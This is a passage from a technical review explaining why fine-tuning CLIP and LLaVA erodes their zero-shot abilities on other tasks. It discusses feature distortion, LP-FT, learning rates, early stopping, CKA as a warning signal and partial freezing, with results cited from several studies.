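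| LP-FT | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning was about 2 points better than the probe in distribution and 7 points worse on the shifted images. The probe did better on eight of the ten shifts, all except CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which were designed to copy the original datasets as closely as possible and so had hardly any shift. Fine-tuning also did better when the pretrained features were worse. With an older version of a pretraining method called MoCo, it beat the probe on shifted images of animals by 71% to 66%. These results fit the theory, which requires good features and a large shift.

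Overfitting does not seem to explain this. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate using the shifted test images, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% accuracy and the probe 67.1%.

The feature measurements fit the linear model less well. In that model, features outside the training directions don't move. In a ResNet-50 trained on animal pictures, the features of in-distribution images moved by an average distance of 0.0188, and those of shifted images moved 89% as far, by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction and larger than the measurement error, but it is small. The shifted images were also animals, such as polar bears where the training set had black bears, so they presumably shared many directions with the training data.

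The training sets had between 20,000 and more than a million images, so these results are not evidence about small datasets. Kumar and colleagues note a further problem that may arise with very small training sets, which may not span the target task's own inputs. They cite an earlier study by Kornblith and colleagues, where a linear probe could beat fine-tuning on the target task when there were very few examples. With more than 30 examples per class, fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets in that study.

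### Training the head first

If a bad head forces the features to move, starting with a good one should help. Kumar and colleagues proved that it does when the features are perfect. If the head starts as a trained linear probe, the error on shifted inputs stays at zero throughout fine-tuning, whereas with a random head it is always above zero. They couldn't prove a similar guarantee for imperfect features.

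In the experiments, LP-FT did better on average than either linear probing or fine-tuning alone (see the table). It moved the features by 0.0011 on in-distribution images and 0.0009 on shifted images, about 20 times less than ordinary fine-tuning did. Training the probe adds little compute.

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that this protection is temporary. It analyzes a two-layer network that already has all but one of the features it needs. Between the layers is a nonlinear step, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When only the head trains, it gives the known features the wrong weights to make up for the missing one. Once full fine-tuning begins and the network learns the missing feature, the head has to readjust, and the known features change with it.

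In their simulation, with 20 known features and 4,000 examples, LP-FT did well for the first epochs and then got worse. They measured distortion by fitting a new head to the old task on the fine-tuned features, much like ΔLP. LP-FT ended with about as much distortion as ordinary fine-tuning. Using a much higher learning rate for the head than for the features caused almost no distortion, but took many more epochs.

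Kumar and colleagues had found that LP-FT did better than a higher learning rate for the head on one of their image datasets, so it isn't clear which precaution is better in a real network. The theoretical results don't conflict, because Kumar and colleagues' guarantee covers the case where pretraining has already supplied every feature, and Boursier and Flammarion's covers the case where one is missing. A dataset on which CLIP initially performs poorly, such as traffic signs, may be closer to the second case.

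### From shifted inputs to unrelated tasks

The theorem covers one task under shifted inputs, but forgetting in CLIP involves other tasks with their own classes and heads. Applying the theory to those tasks is an inference that the linear model only partly supports. In that model, if the other task's images were perpendicular to all the training images, their features would not change, and nothing would be lost once the old head was restored. Any loss must therefore come from images that are not perpendicular to the training images.

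Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, give a formula for the effect of overlap. In a two-layer linear network, let $z$ be the features of an input $x$ that is not in the training set. After one step of SGD on a batch of $N$ training inputs $x_i$ with features $z_i$, they become

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z - \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (x_i^\top x)\,\nabla_{z_i}\ell$$

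where $\nabla_{z_i}\ell$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features of $x_i$. The features of $x$ move in the directions that help the training inputs, in proportion to how similar $x$ is to each of them. If the inputs contain no negative numbers, the similarity is zero only when the two have no non-zero entries in common, which is rare for real data. Mai and colleagues use the formula to explain how classes outside the training set can benefit, when they need the same kind of change as the trained ones. For an unrelated task there is no reason to expect the change to be useful.

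*Past, Future, All at Once* (2026) states when an update does no harm. For a layer with weights $W$ that turns the old task's inputs $X$ into outputs $Y = WX$, a small change $\Delta W$ leaves the old task's loss $L_A$ the same, to a first approximation, if and only if

$$\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Delta W\, X\, (\nabla_Y L_A)^\top\right) = 0$$

This holds if $\Delta W X$ is zero, because the update then leaves the layer's outputs on the old task's inputs unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new task's gradients, so it does not enforce this condition.

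When Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, its features for unrelated images (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs) also moved away from their starting values, and the methods that moved them furthest forgot the most. Xia looked only at the features of the target task's own images, using CKA, a similarity score that is 1 if fine-tuning has changed nothing. Across 48 runs on satellite and pet images, runs with higher scores generally kept more zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-100 (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement). The correlation was just as high using the score after one epoch out of six, and it was 0.95 on textures and traffic signs.

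These correlations don't prove causation, because the learning rate varied across Xia's runs, and a higher one moves the features more and causes more forgetting. They do suggest that in CLIP the features of target images and unrelated images tend to move together, unlike in the linear model.

### A head made from text

Fine-tuning can cause forgetting even when the head does not start with random weights. CLIP can start with a head made from the text vectors of the classes, and Kumar and colleagues suggested that this could replace a trained probe. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, 2021) started from such a head and fine-tuned it and the image encoder of a large CLIP model on ImageNet. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.6% to 86.2%, but average accuracy on five shifted versions fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The largest drop, from 77.7% to 65.4%, was on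 ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that an older network had misclassified. On ImageNetV2, the closest copy of the original, accuracy rose by 6.3 points.

The losses on other tasks in Mukhoti and colleagues' benchmark also occurred when fine-tuning started from a text-derived head, and starting from a trained probe only partly reduced them. The quality of the starting head therefore matters, as the theorem implies, but even a good head has to change if the target task needs features that CLIP lacks. The other proposed mechanisms don't depend on the starting head.

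### Image and text encoders drifting apart

If fine-tuning updates only the image encoder, the image vectors can drift away from the text vectors. *Mind the Gap* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies how this happens. In the original CLIP, image and text vectors lie in two separate narrow cones, and their similarities range from about 0 to 0.3. The usual classification loss pushes matching pairs towards a similarity of 1 and all others towards −1. With $C$ classes, each class text matches only about $1/C$ of the images and is pushed away from the rest, so the loss mostly pushes image and text vectors apart.

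When Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on one group of classes after another, the average similarity between images and texts fell steadily, and so did accuracy. During training on a single group, the similarity of matching pairs rose and levelled off before the similarity of mismatched pairs began to fall. When they added a loss that pulled matching images and texts together, average similarity rose, but the model still forgot.

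The size of the gap is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as an explanation. If an image's similarity to every class text falls by the same amount, the highest-scoring class doesn't change, so neither does the answer. Only unequal changes can cause errors, and an average doesn't reveal those. Training both encoders doesn't reliably prevent forgetting either. FLYP trains both, and in the benchmark by Mukhoti and colleagues it usually lost more linear-probe accuracy on other tasks than ordinary fine-tuning did.

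### Absent classes pushed down

Suppose a classifier trained on 100 classes is trained further on images from only 50 of them. For each training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of class $c$ is $p_c - 1$ if $c$ is the right class and $p_c$ otherwise, where $p_c$ is the probability the model assigns to $c$. The 50 absent classes are never the right class, so their gradients are always positive and every step pushes their scores down.

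Mai and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on half the classes of each of eight datasets, then tested it on all the classes. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 86.4% on the trained classes and fell from 57.4% to 39.1% on the classes left out of training. With a ResNet-50 and a dataset of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, accuracy on the left-out classes fell from 23.8% to 3.5%.

To find out what had gone wrong, they split the probability of an absent class into two factors:

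$$p(c \mid x) = p(\text{absent} \mid x)\cdot p(c \mid x,\ \text{absent})$$

The probability that the image belonged to any class absent from the fine-tuning data had collapsed, but the model could still tell those classes apart. When it could choose only among the absent classes, its accuracy rose in the first epochs and then stayed level. The absent classes' scores all fell in nearly the same way, so their order stayed the same.

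This explains losses when trained and absent classes compete in one list, as in a search through a shop's old and new products. It doesn't explain why a CLIP model fine-tuned on satellite images fails on CIFAR-100. All hundred candidate classes there are absent from training, so a penalty they share can't change the answer. Mai and colleagues' absent classes also came from the same dataset as the trained ones, so fine-tuning was more likely to help them. Their experiments mostly used SGD, and the good results were less robust with Adam.

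### Features collapsing onto the training classes

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, propose a more severe version. When a dataset is extremely unbalanced, the head's weights for the rare classes can converge to a single point, an effect known as minority collapse. They treat the absent classes as rare classes with no examples, which would leave the model unable to tell them apart.

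Their evidence is that accuracy on the old classes fell to zero in a small network, and that CLIP's accuracy on other datasets declined as its accuracy on the target dataset approached 99%. These results don't establish that the weights for the absent classes had merged, because lower scores for all absent classes would also bring accuracy on them to zero. In the cases Mai and colleagues checked, the absent classes were still distinguishable. The minority collapse result applies in the limit of infinite imbalance, and a short fine-tuning run on a few hundred images may stop well before that limit.

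## Why might a small learning rate or early stopping not prevent the loss?

A lower learning rate and early stopping both reduce forgetting in CLIP, but settings that teach it the new task well can still destroy much of what it could do before. Both methods are meant to limit forgetting by moving the weights less. A lower learning rate makes each step smaller, and early stopping ends the run before the model has fully fitted the training data.

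### Smaller steps along the same path

The distortion theorem of Kumar and colleagues assumes infinitely small steps and holds at every moment of training, so a lower learning rate can't prevent the distortion it describes.

The model from the earlier worked example, $v(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$ with a target of 4 for the input (1,0), shows why. The table gives results for ordinary gradient descent at two learning rates. In the last column, $v$ is reset to 1 after training, much as CLIP goes back to using another task's text descriptions.

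| Steps at rate 0.01 | Steps at rate 0.001 | Answer for (1,0) | Answer for (0,1) | Answer for (0.6,0.8), old head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 50 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 80 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 200 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 35 | 350 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A learning rate ten times lower needs ten times as many steps, but the model gives the same answers along the way. Cutting the rate and still stopping after 35 steps does less damage only because the model has learned less, so its answer for the training example is about 1.5 instead of 4.

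Early stopping picks an earlier row. After 8 steps, the answer for (1,0) has moved 40% of the way to its target, but the answer in the last column, which should stay at 1.4, has already made nearly half of its eventual change. If the true rule is $4(x_1+x_2)$, the right answer for (0,1) is 4, and no row has a value near that.

This argument applies only loosely to CLIP. The theorem's bound shrinks when the starting head is good, and a head made from text vectors is better than a random one. Real training also uses random batches and often Adam, so it does not follow the path of gradient flow, and a different learning rate can lead to a different endpoint. Experiments are needed to measure how much a lower rate helps in practice.

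### Learning rate times number of steps

How far the weights travel depends on the number of steps as well as their size. Xia's EuroSAT runs, of 300 steps each, are short enough to work this out. The learning rate rose from zero to its peak during the first 15 steps and then fell back to zero along a cosine curve. In both phases it averaged half its peak, so the 300 steps add up to about 150 full-size ones:

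$$\tfrac12\cdot 15 + \tfrac12\cdot 285 = 150$$

An Adam step usually moves a weight by no more than about $\eta$, so a weight that moves in the same direction at every step can travel about $150\,\eta$. If the directions are random, most of the movement cancels, and the typical distance is the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes, or about $10.6\,\eta$.

For comparison, weights in a network as wide as ViT-B/32 are typically around 0.01. Both this figure and the estimates in the table are rough. The retention figures are for full fine-tuning of the image encoder on EuroSAT.

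| Learning rate | Furthest a weight can move | Distance if directions are random | Retention on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3\cdot10^{-6}$ | $4.5\cdot10^{-4}$ (5% of 0.01) | $3\cdot10^{-5}$ (0.3%) | 55.0% |
| $10^{-5}$ | $1.5\cdot10^{-3}$ (15%) | $1\cdot10^{-4}$ (1%) | 41.2% |
| $3\cdot10^{-5}$ | $4.5\cdot10^{-3}$ (45%) | $3\cdot10^{-4}$ (3%) | 22.3% |
| $10^{-4}$ | $1.5\cdot10^{-2}$ (150%) | $1\cdot10^{-3}$ (11%) | 3.7% |

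The true value probably lies between the two estimates. The median run in the study completed 40% of its total weight change in the first epoch. By the same arithmetic, that share would be about 28% if every step pointed the same way and about 59% if the steps pointed in random directions.

Even at the lowest learning rate, where no weight can move by more than about 5% of a typical weight's size, CLIP lost almost half of its accuracy on CIFAR-100. This is possible partly because the weights move together. If every weight in a 768 by 768 matrix shifts by $4.5\cdot10^{-4}$ in a coordinated pattern, the matrix's output can change by up to $768 \times 4.5\cdot10^{-4} \approx 0.35$ times the length of the input. The output of a random matrix of that size, with weights of about 0.01, is at most about 0.55 times as long as the input. In this worst case, the change is more than half as large as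 the matrix's largest possible output for the same input length.

The product of learning rate and steps is only an upper limit on how far a weight can move. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned at $10^{-6}$, a third of Xia's lowest rate, but for about 90,000 steps. At a constant rate, a weight could move up to 0.09, 200 times as far as in Xia's gentlest run. When they trained only the image encoder, CLIP kept 62% of its accuracy on their ImageNet classes, similar to the 55% above. The loss was probably limited because their training images, like the test images, showed everyday objects. Even so, the comparison shows that a rate of $10^{-6}$ does not guarantee that a long run will avoid forgetting.

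Training for longer at the same learning rate can also do more harm. In Xia's earlier study, *Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (2026), retention was 21% after 20 epochs on EuroSAT at $10^{-5}$, compared with 41.2% after six epochs, although the batch size also differed.

### Four learning rates, four target tasks

Xia trained ViT-B/32 with AdamW and a frozen text encoder, using three random seeds at each of four learning rates. Xia developed the analysis on two target tasks, EuroSAT and Pets (cat and dog breeds), then added DTD (textures) and GTSRB (traffic signs) to check whether the conclusions held on new data.

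A small validation set, held out from the training images, was used to choose the best checkpoint from each run and the best learning rate. Careful practitioners normally do this, and it includes a form of early stopping, since the last checkpoint is kept only if it scores best. The table shows the settings selected for full fine-tuning. ImageNet-R contains drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes. CKA is the similarity score mentioned earlier, and its exact definition is below.

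| Target task | Selected rate | Accuracy on target task | Retention, CIFAR-100 | Retention, Food-101 | Retention, ImageNet-R | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | $10^{-5}$ | 97.2% | 41.2% | 83.6% | 73.7% | 0.802 |
| Pets | $3\cdot10^{-5}$ | 88.3% | 21.8% | 39.7% | 29.4% | 0.676 |
| DTD | $10^{-5}$ | 71.8% | 21.4% | 33.8% | 38.4% | 0.743 |
| GTSRB | $3\cdot10^{-5}$ | 94.6% | 7.0% | 8.8% | 19.7% | 0.711 |

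The standard deviation of the CIFAR-100 figures across seeds was 1.4 to 5.2 points, which is small next to the losses. A retention of 7.0% means accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 61.33% to about 4%.

The learning rates that performed best were not unusually high by common standards. Across the range that the OpenCLIP guide recommends, $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$, retention on EuroSAT fell from 41.2% to 3.7%, although the guide is intended for much larger datasets.

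The results come from six-epoch runs on one family of models (ViT-B). The loss may also be smaller under gentler schedules, since models that Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned on the same texture dataset kept about two thirds of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### What accuracy on the target task can't reveal

People usually choose a learning rate and a stopping point by validation accuracy on the target task, which doesn't measure performance on other tasks. Two settings with nearly the same target accuracy can therefore perform very differently on those other tasks.

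Choosing a learning rate by accuracy on the fine-tuning dataset can miss losses on other data and even make them worse. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. After ten epochs, learning rates of $3\cdot10^{-5}$ and $3\cdot10^{-6}$ gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet differed by as much as 8 points. Raising the rate from $10^{-7}$ to $3\cdot10^{-5}$ gained 5 points on ImageNet and lost 8 on the shifted versions. These contain new images of ImageNet's own classes, so the experiment doesn't measure forgetting of other tasks, but the selection problem is the same.

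Small datasets add noise. Xia's validation set for EuroSAT had 300 images. At an accuracy of $p = 0.97$, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.97 \times 0.03}{300}} \approx 0.01$$

or about one percentage point. Two learning rates that truly differ by half a point will often come out in the wrong order, and the higher one may win by luck while costing far more on other tasks. For this reason it is safer to treat all settings within a point or two of the best as tied and choose the lowest rate among them.

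With only a handful of images per class, there may be no validation set for choosing a learning rate or stopping point. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) objects to tuning and early stopping in few-shot research because a validation set large enough to find the best stopping point is unrealistic when the support set is all the available data. The best training settings also differ between tasks, and even a linear probe does better when they are chosen for the task.

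The direct solution is to test every checkpoint on other tasks. For example, someone who knows that the model must still recognise furniture and vehicles can keep a few hundred labelled images of each for these tests. But CLIP's users often don't know in advance which tasks they will need it for.

### Warning signs during training

Xia looked for a signal that needs no labels and no images from other tasks. The best candidate was linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the features of the same images before and after fine-tuning. Let each row of $X$ hold the original CLIP's features for one image, and let $Y$ hold the fine-tuned model's features for the same images. After subtracting the average of each column,

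$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle XX^\top,\, YY^\top\rangle}{\lVert XX^\top\rVert\;\lVert YY^\top\rVert}$$

where $\langle A,B\rangle$ multiplies matching entries of two matrices and adds up the results, and $\lVert A\rVert = \sqrt{\langle A,A\rangle}$. Entry $(i,j)$ of $XX^\top$ is the inner product of the features of images $i$ and $j$, so CKA compares two tables of similarities between images. It equals 1 if fine-tuning has left the pattern of similarities unchanged. Xia calculated it on about 200 unlabelled target images, using the CLS token (an extra vector in a vision transformer that gathers information from all the patches), and averaged it over the twelve blocks.

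The 48 runs on EuroSAT and Pets included full fine-tuning and LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. CKA ranked the runs by retention as well after the first epoch as at the end of training (a correlation of 0.96 both times), because their order hardly changed after that epoch. The warmup was short, so the first epoch ran near the peak learning rate, and the runs that would drift furthest had already drifted the most by the end of it. On DTD and GTSRB, the correlation after one epoch was 0.938. A test on 1,000 labelled CIFAR-100 images after the first epoch gave 0.967, slightly better than CKA, which uses no labels.

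A user could therefore start several runs, calculate CKA after one epoch and stop those with the lowest scores. With a longer warmup, the first epoch might be less informative. CKA ranks runs but doesn't predict how much each will lose. At the selected settings, Pets and DTD had scores of 0.676 and 0.743 but almost the same retention, while GTSRB, with a score between the two, kept only a third as much.

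CKA can miss harmful changes too. If fine-tuning applies the same rotation $R$ to all the image vectors, then $(XR)(XR)^\top = XX^\top$ and the score stays at 1, even though such a rotation can ruin zero-shot classification. Embedding drift, which is 1 minus the cosine between an image's old and new output vectors, would detect the rotation. Drift's correlation with retention was −0.92, but the study had too few configurations to tell which of the two signals is better.

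Xia had originally expected a different signal to work. In each attention head (one of several parallel units in a block), the CLS token divides its attention over the 49 patches, with shares $a_j$ that add up to 1. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{49} a_j \log a_j$$

Attention entropy is zero if all the attention goes to one patch and reaches its maximum of about 3.9 if every patch gets the same share. The hypothesis was that aggressive fine-tuning concentrates attention and that entropy would fall as forgetting increased.

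Within each combination of dataset, method and model size, entropy changed with forgetting, but the direction differed between combinations. Over all 48 runs, the correlation between the change in entropy and retention was only 0.36. On EuroSAT, full fine-tuning at $10^{-5}$ and LoRA at $10^{-4}$ raised entropy by almost the same amount (0.99% and 0.98%), but retention was 41.2% with full fine-tuning and 86.4% with LoRA.

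Whether attention spreads or narrows seems to depend on where the useful information lies in the image. Attention tended to spread for land-use types, which show in the texture of the whole image, and narrowed for breeds, which depend on a single animal. Before adding the two new datasets, Xia predicted that attention would spread on textures and narrow on traffic signs. In the later blocks, which determine the overall direction, it spread in seven of the eight texture configurations and none of the eight traffic-sign configurations. Entropy therefore reflects the kind of task as well as the amount of change, so it is a poor guide for choosing between methods or datasets.

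### How low can the learning rate go?

Lower learning rates help. In Xia's EuroSAT runs, retention rose with each cut in the rate, from 3.7% to 55.0%. In the ImageNet runs of Wortsman and colleagues, cutting the rate from $3\cdot10^{-5}$ to $3\cdot10^{-6}$ lowered the score on the target task by only 0.3 points and raised scores on the shifted images by up to 8 points.

Lowering the learning rate further makes the trade-off worse. At $10^{-7}$, ImageNet accuracy was 5 points lower than at $3\cdot10^{-5}$, even after ten epochs, which is a very long run on a dataset that size. Training on a small dataset takes far fewer steps, so the learning rate below which the model barely learns is higher. In Xia's earlier study, LoRA at $10^{-6}$ kept nearly all of CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 but reached only 19.13% on Pets, because it had barely learned the task.

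The one-shot runs by Mrabah and colleagues are the extreme case, with 30 updates each. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, Adam could move a weight by at most about $3\cdot10^{-5}$ in such a run, or 0.3% of a typical weight. Training for more epochs could make up for this, but would also restore much of the movement the low rate was meant to prevent. A low retention loss at a very low rate is therefore a success only if the model has also improved on the target task.

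### When to stop

Early stopping helped only a little on the shifted images in Kumar and colleagues' experiments. Choosing the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted test images, which is not possible in practice, narrowed the gap between fine-tuning and the linear probe only from 6.9 points to 5.8.

They compare against a linear probe on the target task's own classes. For other tasks, the baseline is the original CLIP, and early stopping can trivially prevent forgetting because a run stopped at step zero forgets nothing. The relevant measure is how much the model has lost by the time it has learned enough to be useful.

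Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) directly measured forgetting under early stopping in an older kind of network in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*. They took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 and stopped early, when it reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its ImageNet accuracy had already fallen from 69% to 39%.

They also followed what happens to shifted images during fine-tuning. Across many ordinary models, accuracy on a shifted test set closely follows accuracy on the original one. If $\beta$ is the function that predicts the first from the second, a model's effective robustness is

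$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{original}})$$

that is, how much better it does on shifted images than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Pretrained models gained effective robustness early in fine-tuning, reached a peak in the middle and lost most or all of it by the end. Changing the learning rate, the optimiser or the loss made no difference to the pattern. However, accuracy on the original and the shifted images was still rising while the advantage disappeared. Stopping at the peak would have preserved the advantage at the price of lower accuracy on both, so the peak is not automatically the best place to stop.

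Brief training can also improve accuracy on classes the model hasn't trained on. In *Rethinking Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models in Two Stages*, Farina, Mancini and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 images per class from half the classes of a dataset and tested it on both halves. They used three methods that train only a small share of the parameters: LoRA, BitFit (the constant terms that each layer adds) and LayerNorm tuning (the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers). At first, accuracy rose on both halves. After a breakpoint, it generally kept rising on the trained classes but fell on the others. Accuracy on new images of the trained classes was still improving, so the model wasn't simply memorising the training images.

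The breakpoint can come very early, and it varies a lot:

| Dataset | LoRA | BitFit | LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | about 45 steps | about 22 | about 112 |
| DTD (textures) | about 120 | about 90 | about 600 |
| Aircraft models | about 112 | about 62 | about 625 |

On EuroSAT, checking the model every hundred steps would miss the breakpoint for two of the three methods. On Food-101 and Pets, accuracy on the trained classes stalled or fell at the same point as accuracy on the other classes. On the largest datasets, accuracy with LayerNorm tuning levelled off without a clear decline.

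Farina and colleagues built a method on this finding that tunes the LayerNorm parameters for a fixed share of the steps, then freezes the encoders and trains only a classifier for the trained classes. With four images per class, it raised ViT-B/16's accuracy on the untrained classes from 74.2% to 76.2%, averaged over eleven datasets. On EuroSAT, accuracy rose from 64.05% to 75.10% on the untrained classes and from 56.48% to 91.29% on the trained ones.

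The same recipe failed on EuroSAT with a larger model, ViT-L/14, whose accuracy on the untrained classes fell from 82.90% to 64.69%. The fixed stopping point was evidently wrong for that case, and Farina and colleagues list the lack of a stopping rule that needs no validation data as a limitation of their work. Their untrained classes also came from the same dataset as the trained ones, so an encoder that gets better at satellite images in general will improve on both. The early improvement on untrained classes therefore does not show that brief training on satellite images is harmless for recognising furniture.

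Zhai and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in accuracy on other datasets in LLaVA, the model that answers in text. They trained only the matrix that connects its image encoder to its language model. One epoch on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or a subset of ImageNet improved accuracy on the other two, but that accuracy fell in the second and third epochs. When they also trained the language model with LoRA, accuracy on the other datasets dropped after just one epoch. Training only the matrix for one epoch on MNIST's handwritten digits also lowered accuracy on all three of the other datasets.

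## Why can capabilities be lost when part of the model is frozen?

Freezing part of a model keeps those weights at their old values, but the model's outputs can still change because they also depend on the weights being trained. A capability is certain to survive only if the model can still compute its old answers without using any weight that has changed. A linear probe meets this condition because removing the new head restores the original CLIP. Training a single encoder or a few late layers does not, because every image or every class description still passes through the trained part.

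### Training only a new head

A frozen encoder limits what the head can learn, which is why the probe on EuroSAT was about 12 points less accurate than full fine-tuning of the image encoder. With very few images, a probe can do worse than no training. *CLIP's Visual Embedding Projector is a Few-shot Cornucopia* (2024) compares methods on eleven datasets, using CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Zero-shot accuracy averaged 58.9%, while an ordinary linear probe averaged 36.1% with one image per class and 70.6% with sixteen. A version that blends the text vectors into the head averaged 63.4% with one image per class. Much of the one-shot failure therefore came from the head rather than the frozen features.

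The paper's own method, ProLIP, trains slightly more than a head. It leaves the text vectors alone and trains only the last matrix of the image encoder, $W$, which maps features $x$ into the space that images and texts share. Every image passes through $W$, so other tasks are no longer safe. Ignoring the rescaling of vectors to length 1, one step of SGD on $N$ training images $x_i$ changes the score of any other image $x$ for any class $c$ by

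$$\Delta\langle t_c, Wx\rangle = -\frac{\eta\tau}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\langle x_i, x\rangle\sum_k (p_{ik}-y_{ik})\,\langle t_k,t_c\rangle$$

Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability the model gives to training class $k$ for image $i$, and $y_{ik}$ is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise. Whether or not $x$ shows $c$, the score rises if $x$ shares features with the training images and the description of $c$ resembles the right training classes more than the classes the model had wrongly favoured.

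In practice, ProLIP did little damage. After training on four images from each ImageNet class, average accuracy on ten other datasets fell from 58.7% to 57.9%. That run used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a penalty for moving $W$ away from its original values. ImageNet is also varied, so training on a narrow dataset might reduce accuracy more.

### Training one encoder

Many of the losses described so far occurred with one of CLIP's two encoders frozen. Xia froze the text encoder throughout, and so did Mukhoti and colleagues in ordinary fine-tuning.

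Even a small shift of the image vectors can change an answer. In the earlier example, the cat photograph's similarity with the cat sentence was only 0.02 higher than with the dog sentence. If the two sentences have a cosine of 0.9 with each other, the distance between their vectors is $\sqrt{2-2\cdot 0.9}\approx 0.45$. The image vector then has to move only $0.02/0.45\approx 0.045$, or 4.5% of its length, in the direction from "cat" to "dog" before the answer changes. Freezing only the text encoder or only the image encoder doesn't prevent such a change, because the other encoder's vectors can still move.

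*Preserving Cross-Modal Consistency for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) reports that when the image encoder trains, stored feature distributions of earlier classes no longer match its features. Similarly, a search engine with a million stored image vectors would need to encode every image again. If only the text encoder trains, the stored vectors stay valid, although a typed query may now land nearer to the wrong ones. In experiments by Ding and colleagues, training only the text encoder also caused less forgetting, but the target score was lower.

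In an early and extreme demonstration from 2023, Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14 on each of four datasets, using Adam with a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 128. MiniImageNet is a hundred-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives percentage accuracy after 5 and 15 epochs.

| Fine-tuned on | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
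| Nothing | 77.4 | 95.4 | 76.1 | 78.5 |
| MNIST | 99.8 → 99.8 | 11.8 → 9.2 | 2.9 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.4 → 9.9 | 99.7 → 99.4 | 46.2 → 11.0 | 27.1 → 5.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.9 → 39.6 | 91.6 → 85.9 | 98.3 → 99.3 | 62.6 → 46.6 |
| miniImageNet | 72.9 → 30.9 | 89.2 → 87.2 | 65.7 → 56.4 | 98.6 → 99.0 |

After five epochs of training on handwritten digits, CLIP performed at or near random guessing on everything else. Ten more epochs changed accuracy on the target dataset by less than a point in every row of the table but lowered accuracy elsewhere by up to 42 points. These results are compatible with the collapse that Zhai and colleagues propose as the cause, but the table reports only accuracy. They also used whole training sets, so five epochs came to roughly 2,000 steps, far more than a run on a few hundred photographs would take.

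### A frozen image encoder in LLaVA

Zhai and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA for three epochs with its image encoder frozen, using the same four datasets rewritten as questions and answers ("The object is a(n) airplane."). In one version they trained only the matrix between the image encoder and the language model, and in the other they also trained the language model with LoRA. Each test question listed the possible classes, and they used GPT-3.5 to judge whether the reply matched the label.

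LLaVA was a poor image classifier even before fine-tuning. The 7-billion-parameter version got 56.7% on CIFAR-10, while its image encoder alone gets 95.4%. The next table shows the effect of fine-tuning that model on CIFAR-10.

| What trained | CIFAR-10 (target) | CIFAR-100 | miniImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7 | 34.5 | 14.1 | 57.0 |
| Matrix, 1 epoch | 90.5 | 47.3 | 34.9 | 20.5 |
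| Matrix, 3 epochs | 92.2 | 36.2 | 30.8 | 17.1 |
| Matrix and language model, 1 epoch | 89.9 | 0.4 | 15.6 | 0.0 |
| Matrix and language model, 3 epochs | 94.6 | 3.1 | 17.9 | 2.8 |

The image features are identical in every row. The early gain on other photographs, described above, presumably came from a better connection between image features and words. The gain wasn't universal, since one epoch on miniImageNet lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.7% to 49.5%. Also training the language model raised the final target score by only 2.4 points and almost eliminated accuracy on CIFAR-100. The target scores are also inflated, because Zhai and colleagues tested on a random fifth of the training data.

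After LoRA training on CIFAR-10, the model mislabeled miniImageNet pictures as the CIFAR-10 class they most resembled. It called 95% of French bulldogs "dog", 74% of Arctic foxes "dog" and 75% of aircraft carriers "ship". A model trained on digits described one picture as "The airplane is 8."

Whether such a reply counts as forgetting depends on the scoring. GPT-3.5 marked it wrong, but Zhai and colleagues also tried a lenient method that picks the class whose CLIP text vector is closest to the reply, which would accept "airplane" here. After only the matrix was trained on MNIST for three epochs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 9.3% when scored by GPT-3.5 and 80.9% with the lenient method, compared with 68.1% for the original model under lenient scoring. The fine-tuned model could still recognise the objects but had lost the ability to answer properly. When the language part was trained on CIFAR-10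 instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 44.9% to 6.1% even with lenient scoring.

### Freezing the early layers

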